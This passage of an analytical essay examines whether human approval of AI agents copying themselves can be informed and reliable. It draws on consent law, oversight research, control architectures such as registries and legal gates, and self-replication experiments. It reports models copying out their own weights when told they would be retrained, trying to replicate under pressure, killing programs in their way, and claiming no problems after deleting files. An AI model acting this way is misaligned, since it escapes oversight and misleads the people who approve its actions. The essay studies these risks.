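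The better response is to justify the conditions by safety rather than by the approver's autonomy. Doctors inform patients out of respect for their right to run their own lives, and this applies even to a patient who would have made the same choice in ignorance. An approval clause exists so that a person can stop a dangerous copy, and an engineer is unlikely to recognise one if she does not know what the request means. On this reasoning, her understanding is valuable only if it leads her to refuse the requests she should refuse. Whether it does is a factual question, and if it does not, the stricter view loses most of its appeal.

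The change of reason also means that the standard for approving a copy should in one respect be stricter than the standard for consenting to surgery. A patient may decline to hear about the risks. She may even decide irrationally, as Lord Templeman, one of the judges in an earlier British case, accepted. She has these freedoms because the body is hers. An approver who did the same would be risking other people's safety, so a sensible clause would require her to hear the information and to have a good reason for approving.

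### Ethics committees and company boards

Research ethics committees are a closer model, because their members approve risks to other people. In the United States, federal rules require these committees to have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one who has no other connection with the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may not help review a study. The committee must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, so its members have to judge whether a study is justified as well as understand it. By these standards, an engineer working to a deadline should not review her own agent's request to copy itself.

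A researcher normally needs both a committee's approval and the subjects' consent, and the committee can generally waive consent only where a study poses minimal risk. The people whom a runaway copy might harm have no practical way to consent, so anyone who applied this model strictly would probably refuse much copying outright. *The Nuremberg Code* similarly forbids experiments, even with the subject's consent, when there is prior reason to believe they will cause death or disabling injury, except perhaps when doctors experiment on themselves. It also lets the subject stop the experiment, which suggests that an approver should have a reliable way to stop the copies she allows.

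However, committees often take weeks to review an application. That delay might be acceptable for a request to run a model on machines outside the developer's control, but it would be too long for an agent that needs a sub-agent for the next ten minutes.

Company directors are another useful comparison, since they make decisions with other people's money and sometimes must do so quickly. The leading case on their duty to inform themselves is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of Trans Union, had negotiated a sale of the company to the financier Jay Pritzker at $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. He called a board meeting for a Saturday in September 1980, and most directors learned of the sale only when they arrived.

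Van Gorkom spoke for about twenty minutes. The directors had no written summary of the deal and no study of what the company was worth, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for them to read. They did not ask how Van Gorkom had arrived at $55. It came largely from a calculation of what a buyer could afford to borrow, which is a poor measure of the company's value. The directors approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom, who had not read the agreement either, signed it that evening.

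The court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. American judges usually leave business decisions alone, even bad ones, but this protection covers only directors who have informed themselves using the information reasonably available to them. The directors could not use their reliance on Van Gorkom's presentation as a defense, because he did not know the essential terms of the document he was describing. An engineer who relies on the agent's own unchecked summary of its request is in a similar position.

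*Van Gorkom* answers part of the formalist's worry about judging states of mind. The court looked at which documents the directors had, how long they took and what they asked, so it did not have to work out what each director privately understood. An inspector could examine the same things in the records of an approval. The engineer would fare badly in such an inspection, having had one line of text and taken two seconds to approve.

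Two of the five judges dissented. One of them thought that these experienced directors knew their company well enough to make an informed decision on the spot. The same argument is the best defence of the engineer who designed the worker pool. Critics complained that boards responded to the ruling by buying expensive outside opinions to put on file. In 1986 Delaware let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness, and many did. The standard remained law, but directors had much less to fear from breaching it. An approval clause would need some consequence that developers could not opt out of, such as a bar on starting the copy.

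### Whether informed consent asks too much

The British philosopher O'Neill has long argued that medical ethicists expect too much of consent. In *Some limits of informed consent* (O'Neill, 2003), she doubts that its purpose is to support autonomy, since people mean many different things by that word. She thinks a better reason to take consent seriously is that it assures patients and others that nobody has deceived or coerced them. This reason applies to AI self-copying better than the appeal to autonomy does, because an approver whom the requesting system has deceived is no use as a safeguard, whoever bears the risk.

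She also describes consent as a *propositional attitude*, meaning an attitude to a statement under a particular wording. As with belief, a person can consent to an event under one description and not another. If the engineer consents to forty workers, and the workers are copies, she has not necessarily consented to forty copies. A better description helps, but it will still leave something out. The engineer could agree to forty copies without agreeing to the emails that the ninth will send on Thursday. Manson and O'Neill conclude that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and that making it more specific does not always make it ethically better.

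The stricter view does not demand full understanding. If it did, this objection would defeat it. Faden and Beauchamp ask only for substantial understanding, and they reject the claim that true informed consent is never possible. The D.C. Circuit likewise thought that a doctor could explain what was at stake in plain words, without giving the patient "a short medical education". The engineer would need to know that the workers are agents, what they can reach, whether they can multiply, and how someone would stop them, but she would not need to foresee every email.

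That reply is weaker for AI than for surgery. Spence could have told Canterbury that about one such operation in a hundred ends in paralysis, because surgeons had performed the operation many times. Developers do not have a comparable record for copies of a new model, and a doctor's duty to disclose does not cover risks he does not know about. An AI making an honest request might have to tell the engineer that nobody knows how likely a bad outcome is. She could understand that, and it would often be a good reason to refuse.

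O'Neill also complains that consent procedures can crowd out what they are supposed to protect. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (O'Neill, 2002), she asks whether medicine has gained autonomy and lost trust. Manson and O'Neill hope that reformers will cut back what they call the "juggernaut of informed consent requirements" (quoted in Testing Treatments, *Rethinking informed consent*). A hospital can collect signatures on long forms without being any more trustworthy, and a developer could do the same with permission prompts. It might replace "scale worker pool to 40" with three pages of warnings that few engineers would read. The developer could then defend itself more easily by pointing to the log when something went wrong, even though the engineer was no better informed.

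The UK Supreme Court considered a milder version of this complaint, that doctors do not have time for the discussions it wanted. It replied that the law has to impose the duty so that even hurried doctors "are obliged to pause". But it is harder for a rule to make people think than to make them pause, and a developer in a hurry has a strong incentive to shorten the pause.

Faden and Beauchamp doubt that anyone can say what percentage of consents must be genuine for a rule to be acceptable, so they compare rules with each other. Other things being equal, one rule is better than another if it produces more genuine consents, rejects fewer genuine ones and accepts fewer that are not genuine. Suppose that 30 of every 100 approvals for copying are informed and 70 are nominal. A rule that requires only a click accepts all 100. A rule that also requires the approver to wait a day and explain the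 request in her own words might stop 60 of the nominal approvals, along with 5 informed ones from people who had already thought the request through.

On these invented figures, the test does not show which rule is better, because the second rule accepts far fewer nominal approvals but also rejects some informed ones. Choosing between them is hard in medicine, where rejecting a genuine consent denies a patient control over her own body. The choice is much easier for self-copying, because wrongly rejecting an approval usually delays the company by a day, while wrongly accepting one could release a copy that nobody can retrieve. A three-page warning that stopped none of the 70 would fail the same test, however thorough it looked.

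## The view that case-by-case human approval cannot be made reliable

The comparison of approval rules used invented figures, in which a day's wait and an explanation in the engineer's own words stopped 60 of 70 nominal approvals. Sceptics doubt that any procedure would do so well for long. They expect a person who answers an agent's requests all day to approve them with a two-second click, and they don't think better prompts or sterner warnings will make much difference.

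Sceptics draw their evidence largely from places that have already tried keeping a human in the loop, such as courts, welfare offices and ships. Policymakers mostly assume that human approval can be made reliable. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) says that "keep a human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

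### What governments ask of human overseers

Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents from around the world for *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two disputed kinds of American risk-assessment tool, one for criminal justice and one for child welfare. He used "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial. An engineer answering a permission prompt is in much the same position as that judge.

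The policies differ in how much they require of the person. The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a company might try to comply by adding very little human involvement. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State allows some government uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review", which sounds closer to informed approval.

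Green then compared these demands with published research on how people work with algorithms. He concluded that the vast majority of it suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions the policies give them. If he is right, a clause that requires "meaningful" or "informed" approval requires something people mostly can't provide. He also argued that the policies do harm by giving officials a false sense of security about faulty algorithms. An approval clause could have the same effect if a regulator relied on an engineer's approval to allow self-copying agents that it would otherwise have refused.

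Green was writing about algorithms that help officials make decisions about people. An engineer approving a copy has an easier task in one way, because some of what she needs to know has a definite answer, such as whether a worker can start more workers, while a judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. But an agent might choose its wording to get her approval, which a risk score doesn't do.

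### Adding a person to fix a machine

In *Humans in the Loop*, law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) try to explain why human oversight so often disappoints. They call the usual mistake the *MABA-MABA trap*, after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker sees that algorithms are bad at judging context and people are good at it, and so adds a person. The lists leave out what happens when the two work together. The person may be too slow for the machine, defer to it, or lose her own skill through disuse. It is also somewhat circular to ask people to check a system built to do better than people.

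One of the sceptics' examples supports their view less than it first appears to. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed.

The 44% error rate in Michigan is very high, but it is compatible with reviewers having caught most of the errors put in front of them. Suppose they started with the same mix as the program, 93 false accusations for every 7 true ones. To end up with only 44% false, they must have rejected at least 94% of the false ones. That assumption may well be wrong, since the cases that reached a human could have been better founded to begin with. But the figures don't rule it out, so they can't show that human review fails.

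Crootof and colleagues also list nine roles that a person in the loop might play, and complain that policymakers rarely say which they want. Someone who approves self-copying could fill several of these roles. She might correct errors by refusing dangerous copies, take responsibility for the copies she allows, or slow the AI down. A careless approver won't correct errors but still slows the AI a little. At two seconds a click, one person could approve 14,400 requests in an eight-hour day, and if each request covered forty copies, that would be 576,000 copies. So the delay is a weak safeguard unless the rules also limit how many copies one click can allow.

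### Who takes the blame

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the captain had been running a new navigation system in manual mode because it had proved prone to errors. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let different helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

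The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the captain's position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in an automated system, the nearest human takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its builders.

This is awkward for the view that a clear yes is enough, because the engineer's name in the log can protect whoever designed the prompt from blame. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law-journal article, proposes a regulatory scheme that would shift liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it, such as the people who design AI products. That would be fairer to the engineer, but it wouldn't help her spot a dangerous request.

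People who accept all of this still disagree about what should replace her click, or whether anything should.

### Deciding before the agent asks

If nobody can review requests one at a time, a person could decide in advance which copies to allow, which changes the person's role. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes a human in the loop, who takes part in the system's operation, from a human in command, who determines at a high level how the system works.

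In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) give a detailed version for copying. In their proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a registry ties every AI agent to a legally responsible person, and machine-readable legal documents state what the agent may do. A software gate called the legal interlock checks each act against those documents beforehand and can allow it, deny it, or escalate it to the responsible person for a decision.

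The organisation that deploys the agent writes a policy on copying before any copy exists. The policy states whether the agent may copy itself and for what purpose, how many copies it may make, how many generations of copies there may be, and which models, platforms and hosts they may run on. Every copy needs its own entry in the registry and can have no more access than the agent that made it. When the responsible person revokes an agent's authority, its copies lose theirs too.

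The engineer's company might allow 40 copies per agent, for data jobs only, on its own servers and limited to one generation. The request to scale the worker pool would then go through without anyone having to approve it, and any attempt by a worker to start more workers would fail. The depth limit matters because each copy could otherwise make 40 more. Two generations would allow 1,640 copies and three would allow 65,640, unless the policy also capped the total, as AULA allows.

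Blycha and colleagues decide these things in advance because agents copy themselves at machine speed, which "leaves no time to decide the question" at each copy. That is an overstatement, because the gate could hold a copy for as long as a person needs. The delay is a real drawback that the company would rather avoid, particularly when an agent needs a sub-agent for ten minutes' work, but no physical limit prevents the company from waiting.

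The bigger difficulty is that someone still has to approve the policy. A manager who signs it may not have noticed that changing "one generation" to "three" adds more than 65,000 possible copies. An AI agent may have drafted the document and recommended three generations, and she may have signed it between meetings. Every question about the engineer's click also applies to her signature, so advance approval moves the problem of validity to an earlier moment without solving it. Blycha and colleagues compare the responsible person to an investor who sets in advance the prices at which to buy and sell, and say that the resulting trades are fairly attributed to him. The attribution is fair, but an investor can be responsible for a trade without having made an informed decision, for example if he typed an extra zero by mistake.

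A carelessly written policy can also do more damage than a single careless approval, because it allows the same mistake every time the agent asks. And, as Blycha and colleagues acknowledge, it does not restrict anything its drafters forgot to mention.

Their best reply is that people can decide much better when setting a policy in advance than when approving each request. In the earlier example, a company whose agents started 5,000 sub-agents a day needed about 167 hours of review daily. If it spent 167 hours once, on the policy, eight people could each study it for more than two working days. No agent would be waiting for an answer, and they could ask a lawyer or try the limits on a test system. All three conditions of informed approval are easier to meet this way. But the company has to use the time, and a signed policy doesn't prove that it did.

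Whether a policy counts as approval depends on the clause's wording. The Seoul ministers' wording could cover a standing permission, but the Beijing scientists' "approval and assistance" fits less well, because a manager who signed a document last spring isn't obviously assisting with a copy that starts today.

### What still reaches a person

No policy covers every case, so AULA sends the rest to the responsible person. She could receive too many, so the policy limits the rate of escalations, both for each agent and for an agent and its copies together. This prevents forty copies from sending her forty times as many requests. If the group exceeds its limit, the gate narrows what the group may do, or suspends further copying until she has reviewed the backlog. An agent also cannot approve a request from a copy it made.

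The rule is clever because an agent that floods its reviewer with requests would lose some of its freedom under AULA, whereas with ordinary permission prompts it may get a string of tired approvals. But the rule limits only how many requests the reviewer sees. She could have a limit of twenty a day and clear them all in forty seconds. Blycha and colleagues say that the quality of a person's evaluation "remains outside the architecture". The system can record her name, so that others can trace a reflexive approval to her. This resembles what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

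Blycha and colleagues expect to train a machine-learning component on the responsible person's past decisions, which could make careless approvals worse. The component could refuse an act or ask for further approval, but it could not authorise anything that the documents forbid. If the records show that she consistently approves some kind of act, however, it could propose a new rule allowing that act without her approval. If she had been approving requests without reading them, the rule would turn months of nominal approvals into a standing permission. She would have to approve the rule, but she may well do so without reading it too.

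Nobody yet knows how well any of this would work. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions, and they have not yet run the simulations meant to measure how much AULA reduces unlawful acts. They also accept that AULA can't stop someone from running a copy of a freely downloadable model on hardware outside the system. It could only get registered businesses to refuse to deal with that copy.

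### Letting software judge the requests

A company could go further and let software decide most requests on their merits, instead of only checking them against fixed limits. Software doesn't tire or get bored, which makes this attractive. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Australian government commissioned, examines failures that include replicating populations of agents and human oversight that "saturates" faster than people can intervene. An automated check would at least keep up with the requests. Whether it would also catch more of the dangerous ones than a person would is an empirical question, and Anthropic has published some figures on it.

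Even if a program caught more than a human reviewer, its decision would not be the explicit human approval or authorization that three of the four early texts call for. Having a human approve the program would be another form of advance approval, and one that is harder to understand. A manager can read a limit such as "40 copies, one generation deep", but she can't read a trained model to see which requests it will allow.

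One way to follow the clause's wording is to let the software refuse requests but never approve them, so that each copy would still need human approval. But most requests to start a sub-agent are probably harmless, so the software would leave nearly all of them for the reviewers. If it refused 500 of the 5,000 daily requests, reviewing the rest would still take 150 hours a day. Letting the software approve requests would reduce the reviewers' workload but would need a different clause, for example one that requires human approval for copies outside the developer's control and accepts automated checks for the rest.

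Another possibility is to involve humans only on appeal, as *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes. That could suit decisions about benefits or loans, where the person who loses has a reason to complain. It suits copying badly because, although an agent that the software refused could appeal, there may be nobody who knows enough to object when the software wrongly allows a copy.

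Software and human reviewers can also miss the same dangerous requests. If a filter missed 10% of them and a human reviewer missed half, only 5% would get past both, provided their mistakes were independent. But if both relied on the requesting agent's own description of the copy, one misleading sentence could fool them both, and as many as 10% could get through. Blycha and colleagues recommend running the checking software on a different model from the agent, partly because research has found that language models rate their own outputs more favourably than those of other models. That helps, although the same false description can still mislead two different models.

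### Allowing no exception

Some sceptics would remove the exception for human approval, because a ban on self-copying has little effect if approvers grant almost every request. The World Economic Forum council's list already omits the exception. Without it, any self-copying breaks the rule, so nobody has to work out what the engineer understood.

Green comes close to this view for some government algorithms. He thinks a government should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human overseer. But he rejects both a general prohibition and leaving decisions to the algorithms alone.

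A flat ban on self-copying conflicts with the routine use of sub-agents. If it covered every new instance, companies would press for exemptions or stop calling the instances copies.

Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that it should cover only copies that leave the developer's control. An agent rarely has a legitimate reason to make such a copy by itself, so the narrower ban would prevent little legitimate work, although it would not cover the engineer's forty workers.

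Another option is to ban agents from starting copies but let people do so. An agent that needed help would then write "I recommend starting 40 more workers", and the engineer would type the command herself. This is closer to the "assistance" that the Beijing scientists asked for. But she could paste in the agent's command in about two seconds without understanding any better what a worker is. In practice, she would still be approving the agent's requests, even though the ban had formally ended approval.

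Green's own remedy for government algorithms would require an agency to publish a written justification before using one, including evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval. If the evidence were insufficient, the agency could not build the algorithm into its decisions. Applied to copying, this would mean a ban with an exception for developers who show that their approvers refuse bad requests. This too is approval in advance, since the public would not judge each request. But reviewers would have better evidence than a log of approvals, especially if it included results from tests using planted requests that approvers should refuse.

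### Repairing the conditions of oversight

The remaining response keeps the human approver but changes her working conditions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because using AI systems for long periods wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. They blame the way developers design and deploy agents, and think better design could counteract much of the damage.

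Part of their explanation is that the approver, who wants the agent to finish her task, is also supposed to judge its steps, foresee what could go wrong and give permission. To do that properly, she has to follow plans, tool calls and messages that the agent produces faster than she can read, so she takes shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The engineer's equivalent shortcut is to assume that a worker is an ordinary worker because previous ones were.

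The rest of the explanation is what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an *irony of automation*. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. An engineer who once designed worker pools by hand would see immediately that forty self-copying agents are unusual, but she might not notice after two years of letting an agent manage the pool.

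The paper's main remedies are interfaces that slow the approver down at important moments and help her regain a sense of what the agent is doing, along with training, reviewer rotation and practice to maintain reviewers' skills. It argues a position and reviews other people's work, but does not test whether these remedies succeed. Some of the evidence it reviews is preliminary, including self-reports from programmers and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI help.

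A committed sceptic would say that if the work itself wears people down, better working conditions will only slow the decline. Crootof and colleagues are more hopeful. They want regulators to design rules for the whole system of person and machine, as they say regulators have done successfully for railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, in which faulty instruments showed an open valve as closed, the nuclear industry came to see such accidents as failures of people and machines together. It did not conclude that reactors should have no operators. So two of the works that sceptics would most naturally cite support the milder claim that human oversight fails when nobody designs for it.

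The comparison with a reactor has limits, though. An operator works with one plant whose design changes slowly, and the plant doesn't write the messages on her screen. The commercial pressure to build more reactors is also much weaker. An AI developer that made its engineer spend twenty minutes on each request would lose customers to one that didn't, unless the law held both to the same standard.

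Careful review is therefore realistic only for a small number of requests, which suggests combining it with advance rules. A policy could settle the routine copies and leave the engineer perhaps five unusual requests a week, with enough time for each. This seems more promising than any of the four responses alone. But it runs into Bainbridge's irony, because the engineer would get the hardest requests and little practice at judging them. The company might have to send her some routine requests as well to keep her in practice.

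## Can the approver understand what a copy will lead to?

Even if the company settles routine copies by policy and gives the engineer an hour for each of five unusual requests a week, she can't give an informed approval unless she can find out in that hour what the copies will lead to. Some of the answers are in the company's own systems, some are predictions, and a few don't exist yet.

| What she needs to know | Facts she could look up | Forecasts | What nobody can now state |
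|---|---|---|---|
| How many copies | The number in the request | How many will be running next week, if copies can copy | |
| Where they run | The machines they start on | Whether they will stay there | Where a copy outside the developer's control might go next |
| For how long | An end time that software enforces | How long the job will take without one | |
| With what access | The tools and passwords they get | What further access they could gain | |
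| With what goals | Their instructions | How well they will follow them on familiar work | How a new model will behave in situations nobody has tested |
| Whether they can copy again | Whether the settings allow it | Whether they could manage it anyway | |
| Whether operators can stop them all | Whether the last shutdown drill worked | Whether the next one will | The odds of finding every copy that has left the developer's servers |

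The engineer who read "Scale worker pool to 40" learned how many copies there would be and nothing else in the table. The developer could add most of the facts with little work, because the software that starts the instances must already have the list of machines they run on and the passwords they get. The forecasts need evidence, and even simple ones can be badly wrong when copies make copies.

### One copy per round

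An agent might make a more modest request, to start one copy, under company settings that let every instance do the same once in each round. If they all do, there are two instances after the first round, four after the second, 1,024 after the tenth and 1,048,576 after the twentieth. If the settings allowed only the original agent to copy itself, ten rounds would give 11 instances, but the approver could see the same prompt, "start 1 copy", in both cases.

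The difference is greatest when operators try to shut everything down. If they have an independent 99% chance of stopping each instance, as assumed earlier, they have about a 90% chance of stopping all 11 but only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of stopping all 1,024.

An engineer who knows the settings can do this calculation herself. To predict the result in practice, she also needs to know how long a round takes and how often an attempt to copy succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of instances after *n* rounds is (1 + *p*)ⁿ, assuming that every instance tries once per round and keeps running. Researchers have measured both the length of a round and the success rate, but only under artificial conditions.

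### What the copying experiments show

Some of the early tests came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In the first, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, a model from Meta made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials, and one from Alibaba did so in nine of ten. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) covers a later test of 32 systems, each a language model with software that let it type commands. The researchers told each system to copy itself to a machine it had access to, but not how. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran separately and answered queries. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, including one whose model was small enough to run on a personal computer.

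These systems had orders to copy themselves and a machine to copy to, so the results don't show that a model would escape by itself. But they give an approver a reason not to count on a model being unable to copy itself. Whether her workers can copy themselves again depends mainly on the access she gives them. The systems also did things nobody had asked for, such as shutting down other programs that got in their way, so an approver who knows what a copy is for may still not know what the agent will do to make it.

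Pan and colleagues mostly chose models that anyone can download, because a copied agent that relied on a model hosted by its developer would stop working as soon as the developer turned the model off.

Also in 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, which tests separate parts of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and persisting on it. They found that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the parts and were improving rapidly.

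*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes later tests at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which an agent without access to a deliberately vulnerable machine had to break in and get a model running there. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 29 of 36 runs (81%) and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%). These figures exclude refusals, which occurred in 4 of 40 runs for Opus 4.6 and 46 of 82 for GPT-5.4. Neither model has access to its own file, so both installed Qwen3.5, a freely downloadable model. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, did copy its own file, and succeeded in 16 of 48 runs.

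In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with one prompt at the start and no human help. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

At the 81% success rate, one approval leads to an average of 377 instances after ten rounds, compared with 17 at 33%. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 6% of runs, which gives fewer than two instances. An engineer who relied on tests of the older model would underestimate the number of instances by a factor of about 200. The 81% rate is also uncertain because it comes from 36 runs. Its standard 95% interval is about 65% to 90%, and that range alone puts the number of instances between about 150 and 610.

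The real number would probably be much lower, because the targets were easy. Each had a single weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5, the success rate fell along the chain, from 19% at the first machine to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Each machine had a different weakness, so it isn't clear whether the copies got worse or the targets got harder.

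Outside experts made similar points. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", Futurism reports. He added that an intruder who sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very easy to notice. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins says that the models performed fairly standard intrusion tasks, and that the most powerful models currently need too many resources to copy themselves this way.

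These are good objections to the idea of an AI worm loose on the internet, but they apply less to a copy the engineer has approved, because her approval removes most of the obstacles the critics have in mind. An approved copy doesn't have to break in anywhere, since the company supplies the machines and the passwords. It also wouldn't stand out much, because, as Air and colleagues note, large model transfers are routine in companies that run AI systems.

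The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator that Palisade also built. It uses the success rates and copying times from the tests and assumes an unlimited supply of equally weak targets. In the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit. The figure gives an approver some idea of how quickly someone would have to notice a mistake, though it is no use as a forecast.

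Anthropic's study of small models on consumer devices suggests a much slower pace. The company reported on 12 October 2026 that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's file) could perform the many separate steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. A larger model, GLM-5.2, completed the sequence in simplified tests that left out some of the security steps. Anthropic expected small models to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

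TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic ran a model with about 25 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost around $55 each. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware, which included Macs and expensive graphics cards as well as more modest devices. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that such a system might take days to double in number, and that the experiments did not demonstrate a rogue AI spreading across real household devices.

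An approver shouldn't assume that a copy needs a data center to survive, or that every round of copying takes the same time. At the roughly 50 minutes per copy that The Decoder reports for Qwen3.6, ten rounds take a little over eight hours. If the number of copies doubled every three days, ten rounds would take a month, and the operators would have far longer to react.

### Whether an approved copy would go further

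All these experiments measure what a model can do. The engineer needs to know whether forty workers with a data job to finish *would* start more workers, and there is less evidence on that. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. But they also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when put under operational pressure and given access to a Kubernetes cluster. Companies use Kubernetes to run pools of workers, so that test closely resembles the engineer's case.

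A model's behavior seems to depend heavily on its circumstances. Air and colleagues also describe an experiment by Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. After this training, it copied out its own file in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without the documents. To make a useful forecast, the engineer would have to know which circumstances her forty copies will meet, and neither she nor the developer can list them all.

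An agent that stores memories and writes its own tools changes as it works, so its behavior becomes harder to predict the longer it runs. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that such agents can pick up unsafe shortcuts, and that safety reminders in their instructions gave only superficial protection. A copy that has run for a month may therefore behave differently from the one the engineer approved. This is a reason to put an end time in the request, since it is much easier to predict what a copy will do over a few hours than over several months.

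### How much people take in

Even if the developer put every known fact and every decent forecast into the request, the engineer would still have to understand them. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from clinical trials, where researchers have questioned participants after they consented. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of 135 groups of participants.

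| What participants consented to | Share who understood it |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| The nature of the study | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% |

These figures measure understanding of one component at a time, but an approver has to understand all the important points together. Someone who knows what forty copies can reach but not that they can copy themselves has missed the danger. If the figures applied to a single group of people, the share who understood all four points could be anywhere from almost none to 74%, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. If the mistakes were independent, it would be about 31%.

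The points were also simple. A doctor can explain in one sentence that a participant may leave the trial, yet about a quarter of participants did not understand this. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) also describes patients' understanding of the basic components of consent as limited. Forecasts about copies of copies are harder to understand than any point in the table.

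An engineer has advantages over a patient. She isn't ill or frightened, the subject is her own field, and she can look things up. She would probably do better than three in four on the facts, such as where the workers run. Her training helps less with the forecasts, because few engineers have experience with agents that copy themselves.

### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Studies of AI agents that work on people's computers come closer to the engineer's situation. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had weaknesses that would let them do so. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, one cause was an approval prompt that did not show the user what the action would do. For example, a prompt might show a short, routine-looking command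 that runs a set-up script. By approving the command, the user also approves whatever the script contains.

"Scale worker pool to 40" has the same fault, since it names a command but not its effect. The 31 reports are about 11% of the total, but that doesn't mean 11% of prompts are uninformative. People post reports when something has gone wrong, not when an obscure prompt turns out to be harmless.

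The agents often didn't know the effects either. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Just after erasing a file, one agent said there had been no problems. So even an honest agent may be unable to tell the approver what its request will lead to.

Zhong and colleagues therefore propose showing people the effects after the agent acts, while they can still reverse them. Their system, YoloFS, lets an agent work on files but holds back the changes until the user accepts them. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the system still held back the changes, so a user who spotted the problem could reject them.

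A developer could do something similar with copies by running the forty workers for an hour in a sealed environment and then showing the engineer what they did. She would see whether any of them had tried to start more workers or reach another machine. But an hour in isolation is weak evidence about a week with internet access. Some effects also can't be undone. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a leaked password, which nobody can make a stranger forget, and a copy on someone else's server is at least as hard to recall.

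People who use these agents at work are more confident than this evidence justifies. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 62.6% doubted that agents did what they claimed to do. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or non-existent.

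In the survey, 73.9% of respondents reviewed the agent's changes by hand afterwards. That works for file edits, but a person has to approve a copy before there is anything to review. Sub-agents' activity was especially hard to follow. One interviewee said, "honestly, you can't really perceive that".

Of the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 25.2% said they focused on the command or title. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true share who read carefully is probably lower.

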